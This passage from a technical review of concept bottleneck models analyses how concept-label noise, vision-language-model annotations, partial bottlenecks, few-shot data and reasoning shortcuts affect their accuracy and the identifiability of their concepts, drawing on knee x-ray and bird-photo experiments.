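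The size of the penalty also depends on the assumption of isotropic inputs. Real image features are correlated, so the listed concepts can partly substitute for a missing one. If severe narrowing usually accompanies the omitted sign, the label predictor can reduce the penalty by giving narrowing extra weight, as long as the two keep occurring together.

### Noise in the concept scores

All of this assumes that the model sees exact concept scores. In practice it sees estimates, and least squares reacts to noisy inputs in a particular way, which statisticians study under the name errors in variables. Suppose one score carries random noise of variance $\sigma_u^2$. Let v be the part of the true score's variance that the other scores can't predict. With plenty of data, the fitted weight on the noisy score tends to

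$$\hat\omega=\frac{v}{v+\sigma_u^2}\,\omega_*,$$

so noise shrinks the weight towards zero. The other weights then shift to compensate. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar warn that substantial noise in one variable distorts all the coefficients, but only variables correlated with the noisy one can take over its work. A concept unrelated to it keeps its correct weight.

Suppose the grade is the sum of a spur score and a narrowing score, which each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.6. Narrowing then predicts 36% of the variance in spurs, so v is 0.64. Adding noise of variance 0.64 to the spur score lowers the weight on spurs from 1 to 0.5 and raises the weight on narrowing from 1 to 1.3.

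These biased weights are the best for the noisy data, with a mean squared error of 0.32, compared with 0.64 for the true weights on the same noisy scores. This is an argument for sequential over independent training.

The adjustment becomes a disadvantage when conditions change. At a clinic where spurs and narrowing are uncorrelated, the adjusted model's error rises from 0.32 to 0.50, because it uses narrowing as a proxy for spurs. If a radiologist replaces the noisy spur score with the true one, the error falls only to 0.16, even though the true scores determine the grade exactly. A stronger form of the same adaptation may explain why the CBM of Skirzyński and colleagues lost accuracy when it received true concepts.

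### Wrong concept labels in the training data

Noise can also enter earlier, when annotators record the wrong concepts. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) corrupted labels in two standard image datasets, CUB (the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, with 112 yes-or-no concepts) and AwA2 (50 kinds of animal, with 85 concepts). They flipped each concept label with probability 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and in some runs they also replaced species labels at the same rate. Flipping only the concept labels did almost as much damage as corrupting both concept and species labels.

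With independent training, accuracy on birds fell from 74.3% with clean labels to 57.7% at 10% noise and 4.0% at 40%. Accuracy on animals fell less, from 86.5% with clean labels to 77.1% at 30% noise and 41.9% at 40%. On birds, the outcome also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the two parts.

| Noise level (birds) | Independent: species accuracy | Sequential: species accuracy | Joint: species accuracy | Independent and sequential: concept accuracy | Joint: concept accuracy |
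|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 69.2% | 91.6% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 59.8% | 89.1% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 50.1% | 85.4% | 57.3% |

At 40% noise, the jointly trained model still predicted the species correctly half the time, but its concept predictions were barely better than chance. Its concept values must have carried species information largely unrelated to the concepts they were named after, which is leakage. A standard model isn't trained on concept labels, so errors in them would not affect it, and Koh and colleagues' standard model identified 82.5% of the birds in this dataset correctly. The harm from badly labelled concepts can therefore far exceed any benefit from concept supervision.

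A concept can still be learned from randomly flipped labels, given enough data, if the flip probability γ is below one half. Without flips, the concept is labeled present in every image that has it and in none that lack it, a difference in rates of 1. Flips shrink this difference to 1 − 2γ, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2γ)², which is about 3 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, while AwA2 has more than 700 images per animal class, which could explain why models trained on AwA2 tolerated more noise.

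Random flips can also make most records of a rare concept false. At 40% noise, a feature present in 5% of photographs is recorded in 41% of them, and only about 7% of those records are true. Park and colleagues mention this as a possible obstacle to learning rare concepts. Their measurements show that noise harmed some concepts more than others, and they suspect that the worst affected are the more ambiguous ones. About 23% of the bird concepts lost more accuracy than average. At 40% noise, the model was right about these concepts 39.6% of the time and about the rest 98.6% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the researchers grouped the concepts by how much accuracy they lost. More importantly, for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all in the group that lost more accuracy than average. The average concept accuracy of 85% therefore concealed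 how often the model was wrong about the features that distinguish one species from another.

Noise also harmed the label predictor. In independent training, f learns from the recorded concepts, so flipped concept labels create an errors-in-variables problem. Even when Park and colleagues gave the finished models the true value of every concept, the model trained at 40% noise reached only 53.1% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels. With 20% noise, replacing the linear label predictor with a small two-layer network lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.3% to 47.4%.

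Their remedy has two parts. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This raised accuracy on birds from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise, and by one point at 40% noise. It also raised accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% with clean labels, so the method looks more like a general improvement to training than a specific fix for bad annotations.

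In the second part, a person corrects the concepts the model is least certain about at test time. With five corrections per photograph, the sharpness-aware model trained at 20% noise reached 75.2% accuracy, about the same as an ordinary model trained on clean labels without corrections. A sharpness-aware model trained on clean labels reached 86.2% with five corrections. At 40% noise, ten corrections brought accuracy to only 12.4%. The larger gains therefore depend on an expert being present for every prediction, and they disappear when the noise is severe.

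### Concept labels from vision-language models

Pretrained models can now supply concept labels at little cost, and their mistakes are seldom random. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of the 112 concepts each bird species has and trained a CBM on its answers. They report that 21.8% of these annotations matched the human ones, yet the CBM was 68.5% accurate, compared with 74.3% using human labels. The 21.8% can't be simple agreement on yes-or-no labels, since reversing every answer would then have matched the humans 78% of the time. Whatever the figure measures, the small loss of accuracy makes sense because ChatGPT labelled whole species, so every photograph of a species shared the same errors. Consistently wrong labels can still identify a species, although they no longer match the concepts they are named after.

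Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of supervision in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They gave several vision-language models, which relate images to text, the concept lists that human annotators had used, and compared the models' labels with the human ones on three datasets. They measured precision, the share of a model's positive labels that are right, and recall, the share of actual positives that it finds. Both are averaged so that rare and common values count equally.

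The quality of the labels varied widely. On the birds, Grounding DINO, a model that locates described objects in a picture, reached 97% precision and 90% recall. On photographs of celebrities, LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, did best, with 69% precision and 67% recall. On simple computer-generated shapes, CLIP reached only about 30% on both measures. A person could easily identify the colours and shapes in these images, and Debole and colleagues suspect that the models failed because synthetic scenes differ from their training data. If so, automatic concept labels may be least reliable on unfamiliar images, which is where they are most needed for robustness.

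Poor concepts often did not visibly harm the final prediction. The table compares a CBM trained on human labels with a "label-free" CBM, which learns to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores between images and concept phrases. Task F1 combines precision and recall, and concept AUC measures how well the predicted scores rank images with a concept above images without it.

| Dataset | Human labels: task F1 | Human labels: concept AUC | CLIP scores: task F1 | CLIP scores: concept AUC |
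|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Birds | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

On the usual AUC scale, 0.5 is chance, so averages of 0.25 to 0.41 would mean that the scores tend to rank images backwards. The numbers may instead be on a different scale, so the contrast between the columns is safer to rely on than the exact values. The models also used different underlying image networks, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

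To look for leakage, Debole and colleagues took the few concepts least related to the label and checked whether a simple classifier did better with their predicted values than with their true values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label-free CBM scored 0.64 for leakage on the shapes and 0.53 on the faces, compared with 0.18 and 0.41 for the CBM trained on human labels. It scored only 0.01 on the birds, but this doesn't show that the concepts kept their meaning, because the true bird concepts already identify the species so well that predicted values have little room to do better.

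Task accuracy on data from the training distribution is weak evidence for either claimed benefit, because a CBM can match competing models there even when its concept values do not track the named properties. The robustness guarantee requires accurate concepts on the shifted data, and these models lacked accurate concepts even before any shift.

### Leaving part of the bottleneck unlabelled

Another way to handle an incomplete concept list is to add middle units without concept labels and let training determine what they represent. Researchers call this a partial CBM. Hayashi and Sawada analyse it in the Bayesian setting of their earlier work, where a three-layer linear network has an expected error of about λ/n.

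Suppose H₂ of the middle units have concept labels and H₁ do not, with N inputs and M outputs. The 2024 theorem bounds the learning coefficient by

$$\lambda_{\text{partial}}\;\le\;\lambda_{\text{free}}+\frac{H_2(M+N)}{2},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{free}}$ is the coefficient of an ordinary linear network with H₁ hidden units. The proof compares the partial CBM with an artificial pair of networks that share no weights. One contains the unlabelled units and the other is a small CBM, and each has to match its own part of the true function. The partial CBM only has to match their sum, which is an easier task, so its λ can't be larger.

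A full CBM has λ = (H₁ + H₂)(M + N)/2. The partial bound is never larger than this, because many settings of the unlabelled units' weights give the same function, so $\lambda_{\text{free}}$ is at most half the number of those weights. With 100 inputs, one output and ten units, the full CBM has λ = 505. If five units lose their concept labels, and the task label depends on something the other five concepts don't capture, the bound is 50 + 252.5 = 302.5.

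Hayashi and Sawada read this as showing that the partial CBM outperforms the full one. They note that the two models observe different numbers of concepts, and here that difference accounts for the whole improvement. The full CBM's 505 includes 250 for predicting five concepts that the partial model does not predict.

The order reverses on label error alone. With a single output, the unlabelled units can represent any weighted sum of the inputs, so the five labelled concepts do not constrain the label. The label-only coefficient is then 50, the same as for a standard network, whereas the full CBM's was 27.5 with equal noise in concepts and label, so removing the concept labels loses the full CBM's entire saving. If the five labelled concepts are already complete, the extra units do much less harm, and the bound on λ drops to 255.

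It is more useful to compare the partial CBM with a CBM that has only the five labelled concepts, since nobody would discard labels they already had. When those concepts are incomplete, the labelled-only model has a bias ε however much data it is trained on, while the partial CBM's error shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The unlabelled units remove the bias but bring back the standard model's variance, and they can also let the model use spurious cues that the labelled concepts would have excluded.

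## Measured gains with few training examples

The formulas so far mostly describe linear models, so evidence about deep networks has to come from learning curves, which show how a model's error falls as its training set grows. Koh and colleagues measured these curves for the knee x-rays and the bird photographs. Concept supervision greatly reduced the amount of training data needed for the x-rays, but made almost no difference to the amount needed for the photographs. Much of that gap comes from how people labeled the concepts in each dataset.

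### A quarter of the x-rays

Koh and colleagues put 21,340 of the 36,369 x-rays in the training set, 3,709 in the validation set and the rest in the test set, keeping each patient's x-rays in the same set. They then retrained the models on random samples of the training and validation data. The sequential CBM graded knees about as accurately with about 25% of the data, or some 5,300 training x-rays, as the standard model did with the full data.

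The table gives the errors with the full training sets. The ranges are two standard deviations across random seeds.

| Model | Knees: root mean squared error, in grades | Birds: species misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0% ± 1.2 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3% ± 0.6 |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9% ± 0.6 |
| Standard | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5% ± 0.8 |
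| Standard, without the narrow layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 17.3% ± 0.3 |
| Multitask | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2% ± 0.2 |

The fourfold reduction in training examples on the knee data corresponds to a small advantage in accuracy, because error falls slowly as examples are added. Going from a quarter of the data to all of it lowered the sequential CBM's error only from about 0.44 to 0.418 grades, or 5%. If the excess squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as in the linear analysis, the lowest achievable squared error implied by these two points is about 0.168, only 0.026 below the standard model's 0.194.

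The reduction in training data may also be smaller when counted in patients. The training set has almost nine x-rays per patient, because it includes both knees at up to five visits. If Koh and colleagues sampled individual x-rays, as their description suggests, a random quarter would still include about nine patients in ten. Most of the omitted x-rays would show patients already in the sample, and a network probably learns less from these than from x-rays of new patients. A hospital that recruited only a quarter as many patients might therefore not see the same result.

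All the small-sample runs reused the training settings that had worked best on the full dataset, which may have suited some models better than others. Koh and colleagues dropped the multitask model after the full-data comparison because correcting its concepts doesn't change the grade it predicts. On average, that model already had about 70% of the sequential CBM's advantage over the standard model. A learning curve for it would have shown how much of the data saving requires a bottleneck and how much comes from the extra labels.

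### Why the knee data suit a bottleneck

The knee concepts already came close to defining the grade, and Koh and colleagues made the match closer when they prepared the data. With zeros filled in for participants who never had an arthritic knee, the concepts could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees on the original scale, so they merged the two grades. Without the merge, a CBM would have made a fixed error on this distinction, while a standard model might have learned it from the image.

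The eight dropped concepts were scores for cysts, attrition (loss of bone) and chondrocalcinosis (calcium deposits in cartilage). Each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, which left too few positive examples to learn from. Training a standard model doesn't require deciding which concepts to keep. Someone starting on a new disease with a few hundred images would have less evidence for that decision.

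The filled-in zeros came from grades rather than from anyone looking for spurs. They mark participants who never reached grade 2 in either knee at any visit, so the concept labels for one x-ray partly reflect grades from the other knee and from later visits. The standard model's label for that x-ray is a single grade. It is unclear whether the extra information helped the CBM.

Even so, the network learned things from the concept labels that it did not learn from the grades. Koh and colleagues fitted linear models, called linear probes, to the internal features of the finished standard model to predict the concepts. The probes had an average error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the CBM. Each concept's scores had a standard deviation of 1, so the probes explained roughly 54% of the variation in the scores and the CBM 72%. Knees with the same grade can have different concept scores, so the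 scores add information to the grade.

### Counting labels instead of x-rays

Labeling a quarter of the training x-rays takes about 58,700 labels at eleven per x-ray, while the standard model needs 21,340. For the whole collection, the same ratio of 2.75 gives about 100,000 labels, compared with 36,369.

Some labels took more readings than others, though. For the Osteoarthritis Initiative, two radiologists read each grade and each joint-space score, and a third settled some of their disagreements. A single reader supplied each of the other scores. A fully scored x-ray took at least 14 readings, compared with two for the grade alone, so counting readings lowers the ratio from 2.75 to 1.75. The filled-in zeros took no readings, but the CBM would match the standard model's total only if three quarters of its x-rays had those zeros.

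These counts treat every score as a separate task. The number of x-rays is a better measure of effort when a doctor can add the scores with little extra work while grading, but the number of labels is more realistic when the concepts require a separate examination.

### Birds with one set of labels per species

On the 11,788 bird photographs, the joint CBM and the standard model were more accurate than the independent and sequential CBMs at every sample size. The joint CBM was slightly more accurate than the standard model on small samples and less accurate on the full dataset. Koh and colleagues constrained the joint CBM less on the birds than on the knees. They gave each of the 112 bird concepts a weight of 0.01, so together the concepts counted about as much as the species label. On the knees, each of the ten concepts had the same weight as the grade.

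The bird concepts came from crowdworkers who were not bird experts. They labeled 312 attributes, with one worker giving each answer. Their answers were inconsistent, with some calling a species' belly red and others calling it rufous. To resolve this, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow received that label. They kept only the 112 attributes that the vote assigned to at least ten species.

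This gives class-level concept labels c = T(y), where T is a fixed table with one row of 112 entries for each species y. Once the species is known, the concept labels add no information about the individual photograph. Two knee x-rays with the same grade, however, can have different concept labels.

The table helps because it shows how the species resemble each other, while a standard model's training labels treat the 200 species as unrelated. With five photographs per species, the standard model has only five positive examples of each. Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of photographs with a concept to photographs without it at about 1 to 9, so a typical concept applies to about 20 species and has about 100 positive examples in the same sample. A network can therefore learn to detect black wings before it has seen enough photographs of any one black-winged species to recognize that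 species. This advantage shrinks as photographs accumulate, while any loss from the bottleneck remains, which would explain why the joint CBM led only on small samples. The multitask model, which also learned from the table but had no bottleneck, was the most accurate on the full dataset.

Filling in a class-level table takes the same amount of work however many photographs there are. The bird table has 22,400 entries, compared with about 6,000 species labels in the training and validation sets. An ornithologist could fill it in from a field guide, but Koh and colleagues' table came from a vote over a dataset with about 3.7 million crowd answers. They describe sampling the photographs for the learning curves but don't mention repeating the vote, so even the models trained on very few photographs presumably used a table based on the larger dataset. A project that had only five photographs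 per species would get a less reliable table from voting.

### What the bird labels measure

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the class-level labels with the original answers for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rose only to 84% when the comparison was limited to answers the annotators felt certain about. Some disagreements are annotators' mistakes. Others arise because a leg or wing is out of view, or because the class-level vote hides differences between males and females.

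CBMs trained on class-level labels match those labels about 95% of the time. If the per-image labels are right, a model that judged each photograph by what it shows would match the class-level labels only about 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can reach the higher figure only by inferring a species' typical concepts from other cues to the species. A model could score 100% on the concepts by recognising the species and recalling its class-level labels.

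They then trained the same two models, a joint CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM), on each kind of label. The CEM represents each concept internally by a vector instead of a single number, so it can pass more information to its label predictor.

| Model | Species accuracy, class-level labels | Species accuracy, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 72.6% | 58.2% |
| CEM | 76.9% | 67.5% |

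Switching to per-image labels lowered the CBM's score by 14 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing the species table from the effect of noisier labels, since the vote also averages out annotators' mistakes.

The choice of labels also determines whether the concept set is complete. Under class-level labels, each species has a distinct set of concept values, so knowing them all identifies the species. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the recorded per-image concepts, the best one identified only 37.5% of the test birds. They don't treat this as a strict upper limit, because the annotations are noisy and a network may detect gradations that yes-or-no answers miss. Still, it means the bird dataset fits the theory of complete concept sets mainly because of the vote that sets the class-level labels.

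To find out where the extra information enters, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each concept score could use in their audit. An ordinary network can base a score on the whole image, so they replaced it with networks that compute each score from a single small patch. They then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from these scores. The images were 224 by 224 pixels.

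| Area behind each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

This decline occurs partly because small patches cut off shapes and patterns that belong to the concepts. Changing the network may also have had effects beyond changing the patch size. Still, species accuracy fell by 29 points at the first step, while concept accuracy fell by only five, so much of the information about species had come from outside the patch.

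Even with small patches, the network often responded most strongly to the wrong part of the bird. With class-level labels, the patch with the strongest response lay near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With per-image labels, it did so for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, and the species determines all its class-level labels, so the network could predict the labels for the belly and wings from the head.

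The audit did not vary the number of training photographs, so it gives only indirect evidence about the joint CBM's lead on small samples. It does cast doubt on the explanation that the lead comes from learning visible features such as wing colour. The lead could come from information about which species resemble each other.

### Classes with no training images

A table of attributes is most valuable for classes that have no training images, because a standard model cannot learn what their labels mean, however many labelled images of other classes it sees. In 2009, Lampert and colleagues trained attribute detectors on some kinds of animal, then recognised other kinds by matching the detected attributes to a description of each. Palatucci and colleagues analysed a similar two-step method the same year in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*. If every pair of descriptions differs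 in at least h attributes, choosing the closest description gives the right class whenever fewer than h/2 attributes are wrong, so with h = 10 up to four can be wrong. But the detectors have to work on the new classes, and one that infers black wings from the heads of familiar birds may fail on an unfamiliar bird.

### Few-shot tests with a pretrained model

Most of the recent few-shot evidence comes from bottlenecks that use CLIP to score images against concept phrases, without human concept labels. Information about the concepts comes instead from CLIP's training images and text, and from the language model that proposes the phrases. These experiments test whether adding a bottleneck to a pretrained encoder helps, so they provide no direct evidence about concept supervision. The usual baseline is a linear probe on CLIP's image features.

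*Language in a Bottle* (2022) introduced a model of this kind called LaBo. The table compares LaBo's accuracy with a linear probe's as the number of labelled training images per class increases.

| Images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 51.7% | 65.1% | 72.3% | 77.4% | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| LaBo | 63.4% | 68.1% | 72.1% | 76.2% | 79.1% | 85.7% |

LaBo was almost 12 points ahead with one image per class, but its lead had disappeared by four images per class. In a separate test on the bird photographs with a smaller version of CLIP, LaBo scored 35.1% with one image per species, and the other method scored 28.4%. The two were almost equal with five images per species, and LaBo was 3.7 points behind when trained on the full dataset.

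The one-image result is partly due to information that the probe didn't have. Models like LaBo get their phrases by giving a language model the class names, so they start with a description of each class, while the probe has only one image of each. Starting the probe from CLIP's representation of the class names would make the comparison fairer. LaBo's training also kept the version of the model with the highest validation accuracy, so labelled images beyond the one per class influenced the result.

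Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found a similar reversal with their own bottleneck on birds, food and textures. The bottleneck beat a linear probe with fewer than ten training images per class and did worse with more. Ten images per class is 2,000 images for birds, about 1,000 for food and about 500 for textures. These totals are about one to four times the number of dimensions in the CLIP features (512), which is roughly where the crossover occurred in the earlier linear examples.

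Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested how the number of concepts affects performance on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. GPT-4 proposed 20 phrases for each class, and a selection procedure reduced these to sets of 20, 30 or 50 concepts. They then fitted linear regressions to the concept scores, using between 40 and 10,000 training images and repeating each run ten times. Smaller concept sets did better with few images, and larger sets did better with many. The changeover came somewhere between 100 and 200, which apparently refers to training images, since the largest set had only 50 concepts. This pattern is expected, because a smaller set requires estimating fewer weights but leaves out more information.

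The curves probably understate how much labelled data such a model needs. The selection procedure tested candidate concepts on splits of the CIFAR-10 training set, apparently using far more labelled images than the smallest samples contained. If so, a model fitted to 40 images also benefited from the labels of thousands of others. The smallest sample, at 40 images, also falls between the concept sets of 30 and 50, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar mention no penalty on large weights. The instability described earlier, which arises when there are about as many examples as concepts, could therefore by itself put the 20-concept set ahead at 40 images.

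The choice of concepts also had a large effect. At every training-set size tested on CIFAR-10, the selected concepts beat those of the earlier label-free method by 7.3 to 17.7 points. These margins are comparable to LaBo's lead over the linear probe with one image per class. A few-shot result for one concept list may therefore be weak evidence about how another would perform.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether the concepts need to mean anything at all. In many of these models, the concept scores are a linear function of the image features, and the class scores are a linear function of the concept scores. The two steps multiply into one:

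$$\hat y = W_f W_c\,h(x) = W h(x),$$

where h(x) stands for the image features, $W_c$ for the weights that produce the concept scores, and $W_f$ for the weights that produce the class scores. If there are enough concepts pointing in different directions, any W is possible, and the bottleneck can represent exactly the same classifiers as a linear probe.

Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept phrases with random strings of letters. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo dataset, a linear CBM still reached more than 85% accuracy, about the same as with relevant concepts. After they added a nonlinear step before the concept scores, random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The nonlinear model with relevant concepts scored 85.5%, while a linear probe on the same image features scored 91.3%.

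These experiments used the full training data, so they don't rule out a few-shot benefit from meaningful concepts. With little data, many different weights fit the training images, and the concepts can influence which ones the fitting method selects. The equivalence also fails for the sets of 20 to 50 concepts used on CIFAR-10, which are too small to reproduce every linear probe. Repeating the one-image comparison with random strings in place of LaBo's phrases would show how much of its 12-point lead depends on what the concepts mean.

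## How many labels it takes to identify the right concepts

In tests by Tapli and colleagues, a linear CBM performed about as well with random strings of letters as with relevant concept names, so accurate predictions don't show that the concepts mean anything. Even with a perfect concept list and a known rule from concepts to task labels, a model can predict the right task labels from the wrong concepts, because different combinations of concept values can give the same task labels. Concept labels remove this ambiguity, but the number needed depends on what else constrains the concept predictor.

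Suppose a program flags patients who have a bone spur in exactly one knee. Let c₁ be 1 for a spur in the left knee and c₂ be 1 for a spur in the right knee. The flag is then y = c₁ XOR c₂, which is 1 when the two values differ. A concept predictor that swaps 0 and 1 for both knees is wrong about both concepts for every patient, but the two mistakes cancel and every flag is correct. Adding more patients labeled only with the flag would therefore never reveal the problem.

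Concepts are identifiable if the available data determine them up to some stated harmless changes. Researchers usually allow two such changes, reordering the concepts and transforming each one separately in a way that someone could reverse. If $C_i$ are the true concepts and $M_j$ the learned variables, this means

$$C_i=T_i\bigl(M_{\pi(i)}\bigr),$$

where π is a permutation and each $T_i$ is invertible. Swapping the names of the two knees is harmless in this sense, and so is a narrowing score that runs backwards. A pair of variables that held the sum and the difference of spurs and narrowing would not qualify, because neither variable on its own gives either score.

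### Counting the concept predictors that fit

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study systems in which a person supplies the rule that maps concepts to labels, so training only has to find the concept predictor. They call a concept predictor a reasoning shortcut if it fits the training labels as well as any predictor could but its concepts differ from the true ones.

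Their count of shortcuts covers an idealised case in which the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. The concept predictor then acts as a map α from each true combination of concepts c to a predicted combination α(c). With f as the known rule, the number of maps that fit the task labels is

$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbf 1\bigl\{f(\alpha(c))=f(c)\ \text{for every combination } c \text{ in the training data}\bigr\}.$$

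The correct map is one of these, and the rest are shortcuts.

The two knees have four possible combinations of spurs, and α can map each combination to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. To get every flag right, α must map each combination to one of the two with the same flag, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 maps. Four of these only reorder or reverse the concepts. The other 12 give two different combinations the same concept values, so renaming the concepts can't correct them. In one of the 12, the left-spur concept is present whenever the knees differ and the right-spur concept is always absent.

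Concept labels reduce the number of maps. If annotators label the concepts in a set I on the combinations in a set S, Marconato and colleagues' Proposition 5 counts only the maps that give the right value for every concept in I on every combination in S. The last column of the table also requires the maps to get the flags right, which the proposition does not.

| Concept labels | Values labelled | Maps that fit them | Maps that also fit the flags |
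|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 16 |
| Both knees, one combination | 2 | 64 | 8 |
| Both knees, three combinations | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Left knee, all four combinations | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Both knees, all four combinations | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Labelling the left knee on every combination takes fewer labels than labelling both knees on three combinations, and it works better. Once the model identifies the left knee correctly, the flag determines the right knee, but the model can still get a combination wrong if it has no concept labels there. Concept labels alone guarantee a unique map only if they cover every concept on every possible combination. With ten yes-or-no concepts, that is 1,024 combinations.

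Labelling a single concept is not always enough to identify the right concepts. If the task label is the parity of three bits (whether an odd number of them are 1), 65,536 maps from inputs to concepts fit the task labels. Labelling one of the bits on every input still leaves 256.

These counts assume that the concept predictor can make unrelated mistakes on different combinations. Real networks are more constrained, and constraining them further can replace many labels. Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of system on three-bit parity and on adding two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. They trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. On parity, all the models had learned shortcuts, and on addition between 83% and 100% had. When the researchers forced each predicted concept to depend only on its own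 true concept (disentanglement), no model learned a shortcut.

One way to impose this restriction is to use the same network to predict every concept. For parity, the network can then only keep all three bits or flip all three, and flipping all three gives the wrong answer. In the knee example, flipping both concepts would still give the right answer, but one labelled knee would rule it out.

The restriction was not enough in another test, where the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. One system scored 99.3% on the sums and 0.2% on the digits, measured by F1. Adding concept labels raised its digit score to 21.5% but barely changed the scores of the other two systems. Combining concept labels with a penalty that spreads predictions across all the digits gave digit scores of 88.0%, 41.5% and 98.6% for the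 three systems.

On real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions, concept labels raised the F1 score for concepts from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered the score for actions from 71.4% to 68.2%. The model still identified the concepts for turning left poorly, because annotators had often marked them as absent when they were present.

### When the model also learns the rule

A CBM usually learns its label predictor from data, which gives it more ways to fit the labels. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the count to pairs of concept predictor and label predictor. Under its definition, a pair has the intended semantics if its concepts are correct up to reordering and element-wise transformation, and its label predictor undoes those changes before applying the true rule. Any other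 pair that fits the training labels perfectly is a joint reasoning shortcut.

In the knee example, 168 pairs give the right flag for every combination. Eight of them have the intended semantics, and the other 160 are joint shortcuts, compared with 15 shortcuts when the rule is known. The gap grows quickly with problem size. Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones for the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd, with only a few digits allowed.

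Their main theorem gives a condition under which the task labels are enough. If no joint shortcut exists among models that assign each input a single concept combination and a single label, then every model that fits the training distribution as well as possible, including those that output probabilities, has the intended semantics. The theorem assumes that images determine concepts and concepts determine labels. It also requires that a label predictor is never more confident when probability is split between two concept combinations with different labels than when all of it is on one of them.

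Their experiments match this pattern. A CBM trained without concept labels to add two digits had an F1 score of 0.98 for the sums and 0.99 for the digits. It read both digits with the same network, so pairs of identical digits helped to identify each digit, since 3 + 3 is the only such pair that gives 6. When the model only had to predict whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90 for the answers and 0.09 for the digits. Concept labels improved the digit scores on this task. Adding a reconstruction penalty, an entropy penalty or contrastive training (which encourages similar outputs for altered copies of an image) did not improve them further, although contrastive training stopped the model from merging different digits.

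The number of concept labels needed can range from none to one for every concept on every combination, depending on how much the task reveals about the concepts and how freely the concept predictor can mix them. This suggests separating the concepts before collecting any labels.

### Separating first, labelling afterwards

An ordinary CBM uses concept labels to learn what each concept looks like in an image. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) uses the labels only to find out which learned variable corresponds to which concept.

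1. Train an encoder without concept labels, so that it turns each image into d separate variables $M_1,\dots,M_d$.
2. Have annotators record all d concepts for n images.
3. For each concept, run a regression on all d variables, with a penalty that favours using only one of them.
4. Choose the one-to-one matching of concepts to variables that has the largest total coefficient size.

The first step relies on causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the separate factors behind complex data. In general, single unlabelled images are not enough to recover these factors. For example, if spurs and narrowing were independent, normally distributed scores with equal variance, rotating the two axes would give mixed scores with the same distribution, and no number of x-rays would show which axes were right. The encoders in these experiments used extra information, such as actions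 that affect only some factors, or image sequences with a record of which factors someone had changed at each step. A collection of single x-rays has no such record.

The third step uses the Group Lasso, a form of least squares that can remove a whole group of coefficients at once. Each variable $M_j$ supplies p features, one for a straight-line relation and more for curves. If $\mathbf C_i$ holds the n labels for concept i, Φ holds the features, and $\beta^j$ is the group of coefficients for variable j, the method solves

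$$\hat\beta_i=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \frac1n\|\mathbf C_i-\Phi\beta\|^2+\lambda\sqrt p\,\sum_{j=1}^{d}\|\beta^j\|.$$

The penalty adds up the lengths of the groups without squaring them, so minimizing the penalized loss often sets most groups to exactly zero. The largest remaining group indicates which variable matches the concept.

### The theorem and a worked example

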